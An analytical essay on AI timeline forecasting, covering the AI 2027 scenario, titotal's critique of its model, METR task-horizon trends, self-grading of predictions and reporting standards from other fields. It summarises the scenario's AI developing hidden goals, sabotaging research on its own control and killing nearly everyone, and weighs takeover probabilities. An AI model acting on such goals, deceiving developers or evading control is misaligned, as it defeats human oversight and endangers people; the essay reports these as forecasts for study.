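The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of experts who answer questions about AI. Surveying the same people repeatedly can show whether they change their long-run forecasts when short-run questions resolve.

Such questions are also easy to misread. In one of the panel's first results, experts estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, averaging 23%. The institute at first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected it after criticism from titotal and others. An expert who is certain that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will.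 A poll in 2030 can settle the question, but it would only measure opinions about AI progress.

### Holding a broad distribution instead

Short-run questions may not settle the disagreement before people have to act. Ord argued in 2026 that people in this position should hold a broad distribution over the date of transformative AI. If equally well-informed people differ by decades, someone with a narrow forecast has to assume, without good grounds, that almost all of the others are wrong.

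Ord pointed out that individual forecasters already have broad distributions. Kokotajlo, who is known for predicting early dates, thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord suggested that it would be reasonable to mix Kokotajlo's distribution with those of Cotra and of Ege Erdil, who expected the full automation of remote work in about 2045.

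A broad forecast is hard to refute quickly. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If a rival gives it 50%, five years without it would shift the odds towards Ord by a factor of only 1.6, and its arrival would shift them towards the rival by a factor of 2.5.

A broad distribution also helps less with a yes-or-no question, because combining the forecasts leaves only a single probability. A reader who trusts the two groups in the collaboration equally gets 10% by averaging their final medians, or 1.7% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. Ord's argument gives no reason to prefer either method.

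Ord concluded that people should prepare for transformative AI to arrive early without giving up projects that take years to pay off. A book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value under his distribution. One critic accepted the broad distribution but thought most people should still work on the early scenarios, because these are the most dangerous and work aimed at them also helps if AI arrives later. Another disputed Ord's view that AI safety workers already hedge strongly against early arrival, and said too few of them work on delaying AI.

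Other readers objected to how Ord defined the event. His examples of the threshold included a possible AI takeover, a doubled rate of technological progress, and half of all people becoming permanently unemployable. These readers thought the three could happen years apart and that people might argue for years over whether each had happened. Ord agreed that the threshold was vague, but replied that a precise one, such as the automation of 99% of remote jobs, would leave forecasters guessing how it relates to the date that matters, the deadline for safety work. That is a good reason to plan with the vague version, but people will have to agree on when the event happened before anyone can score his distribution.

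## A dated scenario and its grades: AI 2027

Ord kept his threshold vague because a precise one might miss the date that matters. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, chose to be specific. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how superhuman AI arrives, with dates and often numbers. They deliberately included predictions for 2025, which anyone could check within months.

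In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own research. By early 2027 these systems have almost fully automated coding, and China steals the company's best model. AI then improves itself so quickly that within about a year it surpasses the best humans at every mental task. It has also developed goals of its own, and a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the race continues, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer method and keeps control of the AI.

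### A detailed story as a forecast

The authors didn't expect the story to come true as written. Lifland, one of its main writers, said in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. They chose what they thought most likely on the most important points, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to give the AI particular goals, and Lifland recalled giving the ones they picked a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

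Choosing the most likely event at every step would have made the story less realistic. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years, but a writer who picks the more likely outcome every month will never include it.

An improbable story can still be graded claim by claim. If a story makes 20 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is about 1%. On average 16 will be true, so finding only six would show that something is wrong with the story. *AI 2027* does not give probabilities for most of its claims, so a Brier or logarithmic score cannot be applied to them. Graders can still measure how much earlier or later events happen than in the story.

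The year in AI 2027's title was Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when the team began writing in early 2024. By the time they published, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was around 2031, though nearly all of them still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. Changing the year would have required a lot of rewriting, so they kept it. Lifland told Filan that the timeline forecast published with the story came late in the project and mainly explained their reasoning. Readers could easily have assumed that this forecast had produced the date.

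### The choices in the timeline model

That appendix, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", meaning an AI system that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

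Their simpler method extends the trend in METR's task horizon. A model's task horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. They used a stricter version that requires 80% success, and started from the 15 minutes METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in early 2025. They assumed the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed about how long the task horizon would have to be. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work, and Lifland's was 10 years, 80 times as long. Lifland's range ran from one month to 1,200 years. He set his central estimate so high partly because real work is harder than METR's tasks.

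They also assigned probabilities to three possible shapes for the curve. Lifland gave 45% to a constant doubling time, 45% to one in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to one in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three shapes 50%, 40% and 10%. The table shows when each curve reaches each requirement, starting in March 2025 and using only the central values.

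| Each doubling takes | 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 10 years of work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | February 2031 | early 2039 |
| The same time | December 2028 | April 2031 |
| 10% less than the last | August 2027 | April 2028 |

The 80-fold disagreement about the requirement puts the two forecasters 28 months apart if the doubling time is constant, but only eight months apart on the accelerating curve. The full model also added a few months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models than they release.

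It also assumed that AI would speed up research long before it could replace the engineers. Jurkovic's central estimate of how much a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress was 5.5-fold, and Lifland's was 8.5-fold, with a range from 2.5 to 40. These values were guesses, and they greatly affected the result.

Their preferred method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added time for each remaining gap, such as handling large codebases or working without feedback. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland's central estimates for the gaps add up to about 43 months, and those of the professional forecasters they consulted at the company FutureSearch add up to about 75.

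After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median of 2030 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, Jurkovic gave 2028 and FutureSearch gave 2033. Lifland and Jurkovic published all three medians at the top of the page, so readers could see that FutureSearch's inputs gave a later date.

### The critique and what it changed

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and blogger, published a long critique of the model and its code. His main objection was to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The task horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, regardless of its starting value or the length a superhuman coder requires. When a reader reduced the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common date in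 the simulation was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal also fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past about equally well, but one reached infinity by 2030 and the other only a few months of work. With 11 data points, he argued, the evidence couldn't choose between them. The forecasters' percentages for the curves had therefore decided much of the result.

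Lifland's main argument for acceleration is that long tasks mostly need the same general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Someone who can do a 100-year task should need few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one minute to five requires learning many new things. He also expects AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its task horizon infinite. titotal doubted this for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones. Neither argument includes a measurement of how much easier each doubling should get, so 10% remains a guess.

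He found another problem by running the formula for AI's contribution to research backwards, a check anyone could have done on the day of publication. The formula implied that algorithmic progress was about 0.6 times as fast in 2022 as in 2024, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by only 3–30% since 2022.

The graph in which most readers saw the forecast showed a curve on which each doubling took 15% less time than the last. The curve didn't come from the model. One author later explained that they had set the 15% so that the curve reached a superhuman coder at roughly the scenario's date. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the story's prose, pointed to new models that landed near the curve as weak evidence for the forecast. Viewers couldn't know that the curve had been drawn to reach that point in 2027, because the graph didn't report this choice. The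 authors apologised for the graph.

In their fuller reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they admitted some outright errors but rejected most of the criticism. Fixing everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, pointed out moved Lifland's median on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic also disclosed a coding mistake that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. The mistake had shifted the median by about nine months.

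Even after an update in May 2025, Lifland's models gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He said that someone who accepted his other choices but was sure the curve would not accelerate by itself would still get more than 10%. The shape of the curve therefore strongly affects the probability, but a constant doubling time doesn't rule out an early date.

The two sides disagreed most about whether such a model is worth publishing. The authors argued that judgment with a model is better than judgment alone, and that publishing the model had let titotal find its faults. He replied that a weak model attached to a gripping story persuades people to change their lives, and recommended plans that work whatever the date. Some defenders said the model only checked that the story was consistent with existing trends. A critic answered that a model with so many adjustable numbers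 could be made to fit almost any story, which is a serious problem for that defence.

Lifland has acknowledged that he probably adjusted some inputs towards his existing beliefs without meaning to. For the later model, he estimated the relative difficulty of long and short tasks before working out what those estimates implied for the curve. This is an easy way to guard against the same error. But that model gives about 90% probability to some form of acceleration, so it relies even more heavily on the disputed assumption.

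### How the start year changes the trend

The doubling time depends on where the data begin. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months as a compromise between METR's seven months, from data going back to 2019, and 3.5 months, from data for 2024 onwards. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave three trends, each from data beginning in a different year. The table extends each trend from the 320 minutes that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 167 hours, about one month of full-time work, which takes just under five doublings.

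| Data from | Task horizon doubles every | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 2.7 years | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 1.8 years | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 1.2 years | February 2027 |

Each start year is defensible. The longest series has the most data and is least sensitive to a temporary burst of progress. The shortest covers the period in which developers began training models to work through long tasks, which may have changed the trend for good. If a forecaster reports only one start year, the choice can move the forecast date by almost a year and a half.

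Errors in the measurements matter less than that. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, each date in the table would move one to two months later, and a little more if the doubling time also changed.

The range of the tests is a bigger limitation. METR warns that it can't reliably measure task horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. Opus 4.5 was only 1.6 doublings below that limit, so more than three of the five doublings in the table are above it. The fastest trend reaches 16 hours in April 2026, the middle one in June and the slowest in October. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which fits the fastest trend best. But one model at the edge of the test range can't show whether the doubling time will stay constant up to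 a month of work.

A long task horizon may also overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark them. He reports that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would suggest. If he is right, the scenario could match METR's chart and still be far ahead of actual progress inside the companies.

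### The grades for 2025

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions, where 1 means that events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. Overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, reaches 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
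| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% task horizon follows the timeline model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| 80% task horizon follows the published graph | 0.66 times the predicted pace |

The last two rows show grades for the same measurements against different curves. The faulty graph therefore made the forecast look better in 2025 but worse once real data arrived.

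The overall grade also depends on how the results are averaged. The 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which grew roughly as fast as predicted. AI Futures Project considered computing power less important than what AI systems could do, so it grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups, which gave between 58% and 66%. This choice lowered the grade, so it doesn't look self-serving, and AI Futures Project also reported the higher figures.

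The choice of pace changes the date. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence between months 21 and 33 after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, this happens between months 32 and 51, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it happens between months 25 and 39, from May 2027 to July 2028. The authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved their own estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

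Some inputs are much firmer than others. Revenue, valuations and benchmark scores come from outside the project. The size of the largest training run is an estimate, and the forecasters admit extremely wide uncertainty about it. The weakest input, "uplift" (how much AI speeds up AI research), is also the closest to the scenario's central claim. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original starting value. One critic noted that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted pace, and that the 65% figure mostly reflected things other than real-world usefulness. The evidence on uplift was also thin. A METR experiment found that experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools, while the median respondent in a survey of Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI doubled their coding output.

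The authors judged most of the story's non-numerical predictions to be on pace. They considered it accurate that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, and would struggle to become widely used outside specialised work such as coding. They admitted that some claims about how developers train models were already true in April 2025. They also admitted they were wrong to put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, since the real leaders were within about two months of each other. They had predicted that AI systems would no longer behave as outrageously as some had in 2023 and 2024, and left open whether an episode in which xAI's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" counted against them. A reader gave the claim that companies would update models "frequently" a B or B minus because nobody had defined the word.

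AI Futures Project published a spreadsheet of predictions and outcomes, so others can check the numerical grades. No comparable check exists for the grades given to the prose, where the authors settled the unclear cases themselves.

An earlier outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything the authors had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and called the scenario about one month behind. August was four months after publication, so a one-month delay means events moved at about 80% of the story's pace. That is faster than the authors' own estimate of 65% but close to the average pace across their 15 individual predictions. The reviewer noted that the August predictions were the easiest to verify.

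### Medians that moved both ways

In 2025 the authors moved their forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 they moved them to earlier ones. The table shows Kokotajlo's forecasts, and the milestone he was forecasting changed over that time. A company has an "automated coder" when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. It has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

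| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | AGI | 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April 2026 change partly to data and partly to judgment. New models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the 80% task horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change is a judgment that no measurement determines, and at four months per doubling it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

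By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had largely accepted two of the criticisms of their method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they wrote that it was unclear what task horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and that disagreements over the curve's acceleration could lead to vastly different forecasts. They added two more methods, one based on revenue and one on uplift. The uplift method starts with how much faster than normal coding has become, so 1.5 times as fast counts as 0.5. It then estimates how quickly that number doubles and extends the trend. This method doesn't need a task horizon, but it depends on companies' estimates of how much faster their own engineers work.

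The November change followed a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress there was running about twice as fast as in earlier years, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They warned that they had published quickly and their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusion.

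In nine months, uplift had gone from the scenario's worst metric to the one on which it seemed too slow. In February, AI Futures Project had put uplift first on a list of things to watch, so it didn't pick the metric after seeing the result. But the reversal shows how uncertain the February estimate was, and the new one has problems too. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, calling it proprietary. The new estimate also measures progress by scores on well-specified tasks, so it could be right even if Naam is right about messier work.

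The estimated speed-up also depends on the choice of data. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the public models alone could support the view that, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos, progress hadn't accelerated. Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and suspected that many people were overreacting to news they should have expected.

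### What a grade says about the years after 2027

A good grade in 2026 supports the scenario's early claims about how fast AI improves and how much it speeds up research. It also gives some support to the next claim, that superintelligence follows about a year after automated coding. Lifland told Filan he thinks the two are strongly correlated. If companies automate coding early, they will have needed less computing power and fewer new ideas than many people expected, so the later steps may need less too. Research could still run into diminishing returns, which the 2025 predictions did not test.

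The grades are very weak evidence about whether AI will develop hostile goals, deceive its developers and kill people. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 25% chance of superintelligence by 2030, and that the chance of an AI takeover is 40% if it arrives by then and 10% if it doesn't. Her overall probability of a takeover is 17.5%. If good grades lead her to raise the 25% to 60%, her probability of a takeover rises to 28%. A sceptic with the same timing estimates before and after the grades, who thinks the chance of takeover is 1% with superintelligence by 2030 and 0.1% without it, goes from about 0.3% to 0.6%. Their takeover estimates still differ by a factor of more than 40.

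A bad grade would be just as limited as evidence about the ending. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the deaths that AI 2027 places in 2030 move to about 2033, and the slower pace makes them less likely only by giving people more time to prevent them. To conclude that the ending is wrong, a critic needs evidence about AI systems' goals or people's ability to control those systems.

The story's events for 2027 will test the scenario better than those for 2025. Early in 2027, OpenBrain has almost automated its coding and China steals its best model. Later, OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research on controlling it. In February 2026, the authors doubted that anyone could be highly confident by the end of 2026 whether the rapid climb to superintelligence would begin in 2027. If it does begin then, governments and companies would have only months to act on a good grade for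 the scenario.

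## What a forecast could be required to report at publication

The first grades for *AI 2027* came ten months after publication and covered only its early claims. Readers could learn more at publication if forecasters had to report how they searched, as researchers in several other fields already do.

### How other fields handle a search

Particle physicists often look for a new particle without knowing its mass, so they scan a range of masses for a bump in the data. Chance is more likely to produce a bump somewhere in that range than at one mass chosen beforehand, and the ratio of the two probabilities is called the trial factor. The threshold for a discovery is five sigma, a result that chance would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. Measuring the trial factor directly at that threshold takes about ten million simulated experiments.

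Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, estimated the trial factor from about 100 simulations. They simulated data with no new particle, counted how often the evidence, plotted against mass, rose above a low threshold, and used a formula to get the rate for a high threshold. Their example behaved like a search in about 5.6 independent places, which gives a trial factor of about 22 for a three-sigma bump and 36 for a five-sigma one. The correction reduces the five-sigma bump to about 4.3 sigma. The method closely matched a check with about a million simulations.

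The size of a look-elsewhere correction depends on what counts as "elsewhere". Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, note that a student with one search, the head of a programme of searches and the director of the laboratory would each count a different number of places. Physicists formally correct only for the range of the published search and rely on the strict threshold to cover the rest. Grosso and colleagues ask anyone who reports a corrected figure to state which "elsewhere" they used.

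Even physicists struggle to judge a result when they don't know the analysis plan. One group reported signs of a particle at about 151 GeV (a unit of mass) and used a trial factor, which corrects for running many tests, of 5. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) puts the factor at about 12, which gives a significance of 3.5 sigma instead of about 3.7. The larger worry is that the group's choice of tests and datasets may have depended on the data, and outsiders can't calculate a correction for that.

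AI forecasters also can't simulate a history of computing in which transformative AI is not coming. The nearest substitute is to run a forecasting method on past technologies and count how often it is confident and wrong, as Davidson suggested for his own method.

Investors can correct for the number of strategies they have tried. They judge a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by its volatility. Anyone can test thousands of strategies on past prices, and the best will look good even if all of them are worthless. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, calculate how high the best ratio would be by chance. With one year of prices, the best of 10 worthless strategies has a ratio of about 1.6 on average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.3. The investor compares the strategy's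 ratio with that figure instead of with zero. In one of their examples, a strategy with a ratio of 2.5 over five years passes a 95% test if it was the best of 46 attempts, but not if it was the best of 100.

*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) followed 888 trading strategies from an online platform and found that Sharpe ratios on past prices barely predicted later performance. The gap between past and later performance was wider for strategies that their makers had tested more often. But the correction for repeated testing works only if people report honestly how many strategies they tried.

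Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they collect the data. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared large trials of heart treatments. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when registration had become standard, 2 of 25 did. Other things changed too, but the drop is hard to explain without registration. AI forecasters can register how they will treat data that don't exist yet, such as which start year they will use when METR next measures task horizons, though they can't do the same for history they already know.

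To make a specification curve, a researcher runs every defensible version of the analysis, the multiverse mentioned earlier, and plots the results in order of size. The curve therefore doesn't depend on which versions she remembers trying. In *Specification Curve Analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) tested a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, and only a small minority of 1,728 versions gave a significant result. The method is good at exposing fragile findings, but whoever decides which versions are defensible still has a lot of control over the curve.

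In many-analyst studies, other people make that decision. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. The analysts' expertise and prior beliefs explained little of the variation. Such a study measures how much the answer depends on the analyst, but it doesn't identify the right answer.

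Epidemic forecasters have the closest thing to a ready-made standard. The EPIFORGE guidelines (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) list 19 items to report, including whether the forecast was made in real time or afterwards, how far ahead it reaches, how uncertain it is and how it compares with a benchmark. Experts agreed on the items through several rounds of consultation, which shows that the items are sensible but not that reporting them improves forecasts.

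Better evidence on checklists comes from CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials. A 2012 review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues found that trial reports in journals endorsing CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, though only five differences were statistically significant. A complete report can still be wrong, and forecasters of AI in 2100 won't find out within weeks, as epidemic forecasters do.

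### Weighting experts by what they got right

Roger Cooke's "classical model" deals with a different choice, that of experts and how to combine them. It works as follows.

1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for some quantities whose true values the organiser knows and the expert doesn't. She does the same for the quantities of interest.
2. The organiser counts how many true values fall in each of the four ranges these percentiles create. For a well-calibrated expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
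3. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least as badly by luck.
4. A second score rewards narrow ranges, and the expert's weight is the product of the two. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

Suppose two experts answer the same ten test questions. One true value falls below the first expert's 5th percentile, four fall in each of her two middle ranges, and one falls above her 95th percentile, so her accuracy score is 0.83. The second expert is overconfident, with three, two, two and three true values in the same four ranges, and scores 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 450 times the weight.

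Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, reviewed 33 professional studies. They used some of the test questions to set each expert's weight and the others to check the weights. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

Researchers have used structured expert judgment to forecast outcomes around 2100. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment*, combined 22 specialists' forecasts. For a world 5°C warmer, they put the ice sheets' contribution by 2100 at a median of 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. Economists have used the method to forecast growth in income per person as far ahead as 2300. These studies produced distributions for distant years, but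 nobody has checked one against the outcome.

None of the main forecasts of AI risk uses Cooke's weights. AI Impacts counts every researcher equally, and the 2022 tournament published plain medians. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) describes forecasts he commissioned for four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. These now provide 16 test questions about AI with known answers.

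But those 16 questions are not independent, and the accuracy score is calculated as if they were. Suppose an expert underestimates one benchmark in all four years, so all four results fall above her 95th percentile, and the other 12 results split evenly between her two middle ranges. Her score is 0.04, below a common cut-off of 0.05. If the four misses counted as one, it would be 0.69. One surprise about language models could therefore remove most of a panel. Weighting experts by this score might also change the forecast for 2100 very little, because accuracy in the tournament was almost unrelated to views about 2100.

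### RAND's review of the field

In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues rate the evidence about when AGI will arrive by how consistent and independent it is. They give a high rating to trends in computing power, to investment and to the general shift towards earlier dates, and a low one to specific dates. The rating for the shift looks generous, because they treat surveys, prediction markets and computing models as largely independent even though the people behind them follow the same news and often read one another's work. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks, which can make their errors similar.

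Sarma and colleagues' main complaint is that outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential models of AI timelines, find coding errors or vary the assumptions. Single people or small teams built these models, whereas competing groups have refined weather and economic models for decades. Individuals such as Hobbhahn, Hadshar and titotal have done a good deal of this checking, but their work appeared between two months and three years after the forecasts, and no institution was responsible for doing it sooner.

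Sarma and colleagues want funders to pay for independent replications, rival models, a shared record of each model's assumptions, and "red teams" that look for conditions under which a forecast fails. They also want tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months. They argue that the institutions doing this work should be independent of the companies whose future they forecast, and give the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as an example of the problem. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The proposals address the need that the experts consulted by Gruetzemacher and colleagues ranked highest six years earlier. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, most of their proposals will come too late.

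Language models did most of the drafting of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. They found invented citations and misattributed quotations in the drafts. Each researcher checked every reference, but some problems remain.

The review uses both AI Impacts' definition of high-level machine intelligence and a weaker one from a different survey, machines that do most professions as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues use the weaker definition to describe AI Impacts' 69-year gap between high-level machine intelligence and full automation. Readers could wrongly conclude that the surveyed researchers were comparing most jobs with all jobs, when both of AI Impacts' questions covered all work.

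The review also says that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress so badly that the results fell in the far right tail of their distributions. Steinhardt wrote this about the forecasters he had hired through the company Hypermind. At that point his evidence about experts was anecdotal, and the superforecasters in his comparison were a different group, who took part in the 2022 tournament.

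A third error is more widespread. Sarma and colleagues repeat Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public dataset behind this finding didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column showing whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning an unexplained expert opinion. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were each counted as both expert and non-expert.

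Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's background. AI researchers placed 27% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead and 23% more than 75 years ahead. For people outside AI and futurism, the shares were 13% and 50%. The data are sparse, but the groups don't look alike, so the original finding should be set aside. Every group except those outsiders still tended to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. These errors don't undermine RAND's case for independent testing.

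### A short reporting list

A forecaster needs other people to form a red team, but she can publish a page of information with her forecast on her own. The table lists six proposed items for that page, filled in for Cotra's 2020 report. The report is a demanding test of the list because Cotra disclosed more than most forecasters do.

| What to report | Cotra's 2020 report |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses and models considered, including rejected ones | Six anchors, all biological, and 10% for "none of these"; no list of rejected anchors |
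| When the forecaster set the weights, and what she had already calculated | Reasons for the weights, but no dated record of earlier ones |
| The result under each hypothesis, and under other values of inputs chosen by judgment | Conservative, best-guess and aggressive versions, and a spreadsheet for calculating others |
| Definitions tried | World growth rising from about 3% to 30% a year; no dates for other definitions |
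| Dated intermediate predictions, with the rival view's probabilities | A $1 billion training run in 2025 and rates for prices and algorithms; no rival's probabilities |
| A rule for updating | A warning that the numbers were in flux, but no rule for new data |

Anyone can roughly fill in the third item by applying the earlier calculation for the medium-horizon anchor to the other anchors, with the same assumptions about algorithms. Developers can then afford the lifetime anchor in about 2027, the short-horizon anchor in 2034, the genome anchor in 2041 and the medium-horizon anchor in 2045. By 2045 a training run costs about $260 billion, close to 1% of American GDP, so spending can grow only as fast as the economy. At 3% growth, developers can afford the long-horizon anchor in the early 2070s and the evolution anchor in the mid-2090s. A reader who sees only Cotra's median of about 2053 would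 not know that it falls between the dates for the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors and is not the central estimate for either.

A forecast needs clear definitions of its inputs as well as of the event. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* notes that a combined multiplication and addition can count as one FLOP or two. Dollar figures are ambiguous too if chip makers invest in a company that spends the money on their chips. A factor of two moves Cotra's dates by only a year or two, but a forecaster should still state the convention used so that others can check the trend later.

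For the fifth item, Cotra could have given a probability that some training run would cost more than $100 million by the end of 2024, and asked someone who expected slower growth to do the same. The superforecasters of 2022, who expected much less spending, would probably have given a low probability. Readers could then have applied the odds test, which would have favoured her on spending but would not have tested how much computation transformative AI requires.

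An updating rule can also be short. Cotra could have extended her discount for small training requirements by committing to remove the lifetime anchor's 5% weight and half of the short-horizon anchor's 20% if training runs pass 10^31 FLOP, after allowing for better algorithms, without producing transformative AI. Rescaling the remaining weights would raise the medium-horizon anchor from 30% to 35%. At the growth rates that Epoch AI measured, training runs would pass this threshold in about 2028. Readers could then see whether she followed the rule or found a reason to change it.

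### Objections to the list

The list doesn't require a complete log of rejected ideas, which nobody could keep because forecasters do much of their thinking before they write anything down. Bailey and López de Prado's correction needs only a fair estimate of the number of attempts, and a specification curve covers choices the forecaster could have made, whether or not she remembers considering them. The record could start when she first calculates a date, since ordinary software can save each version from then on.

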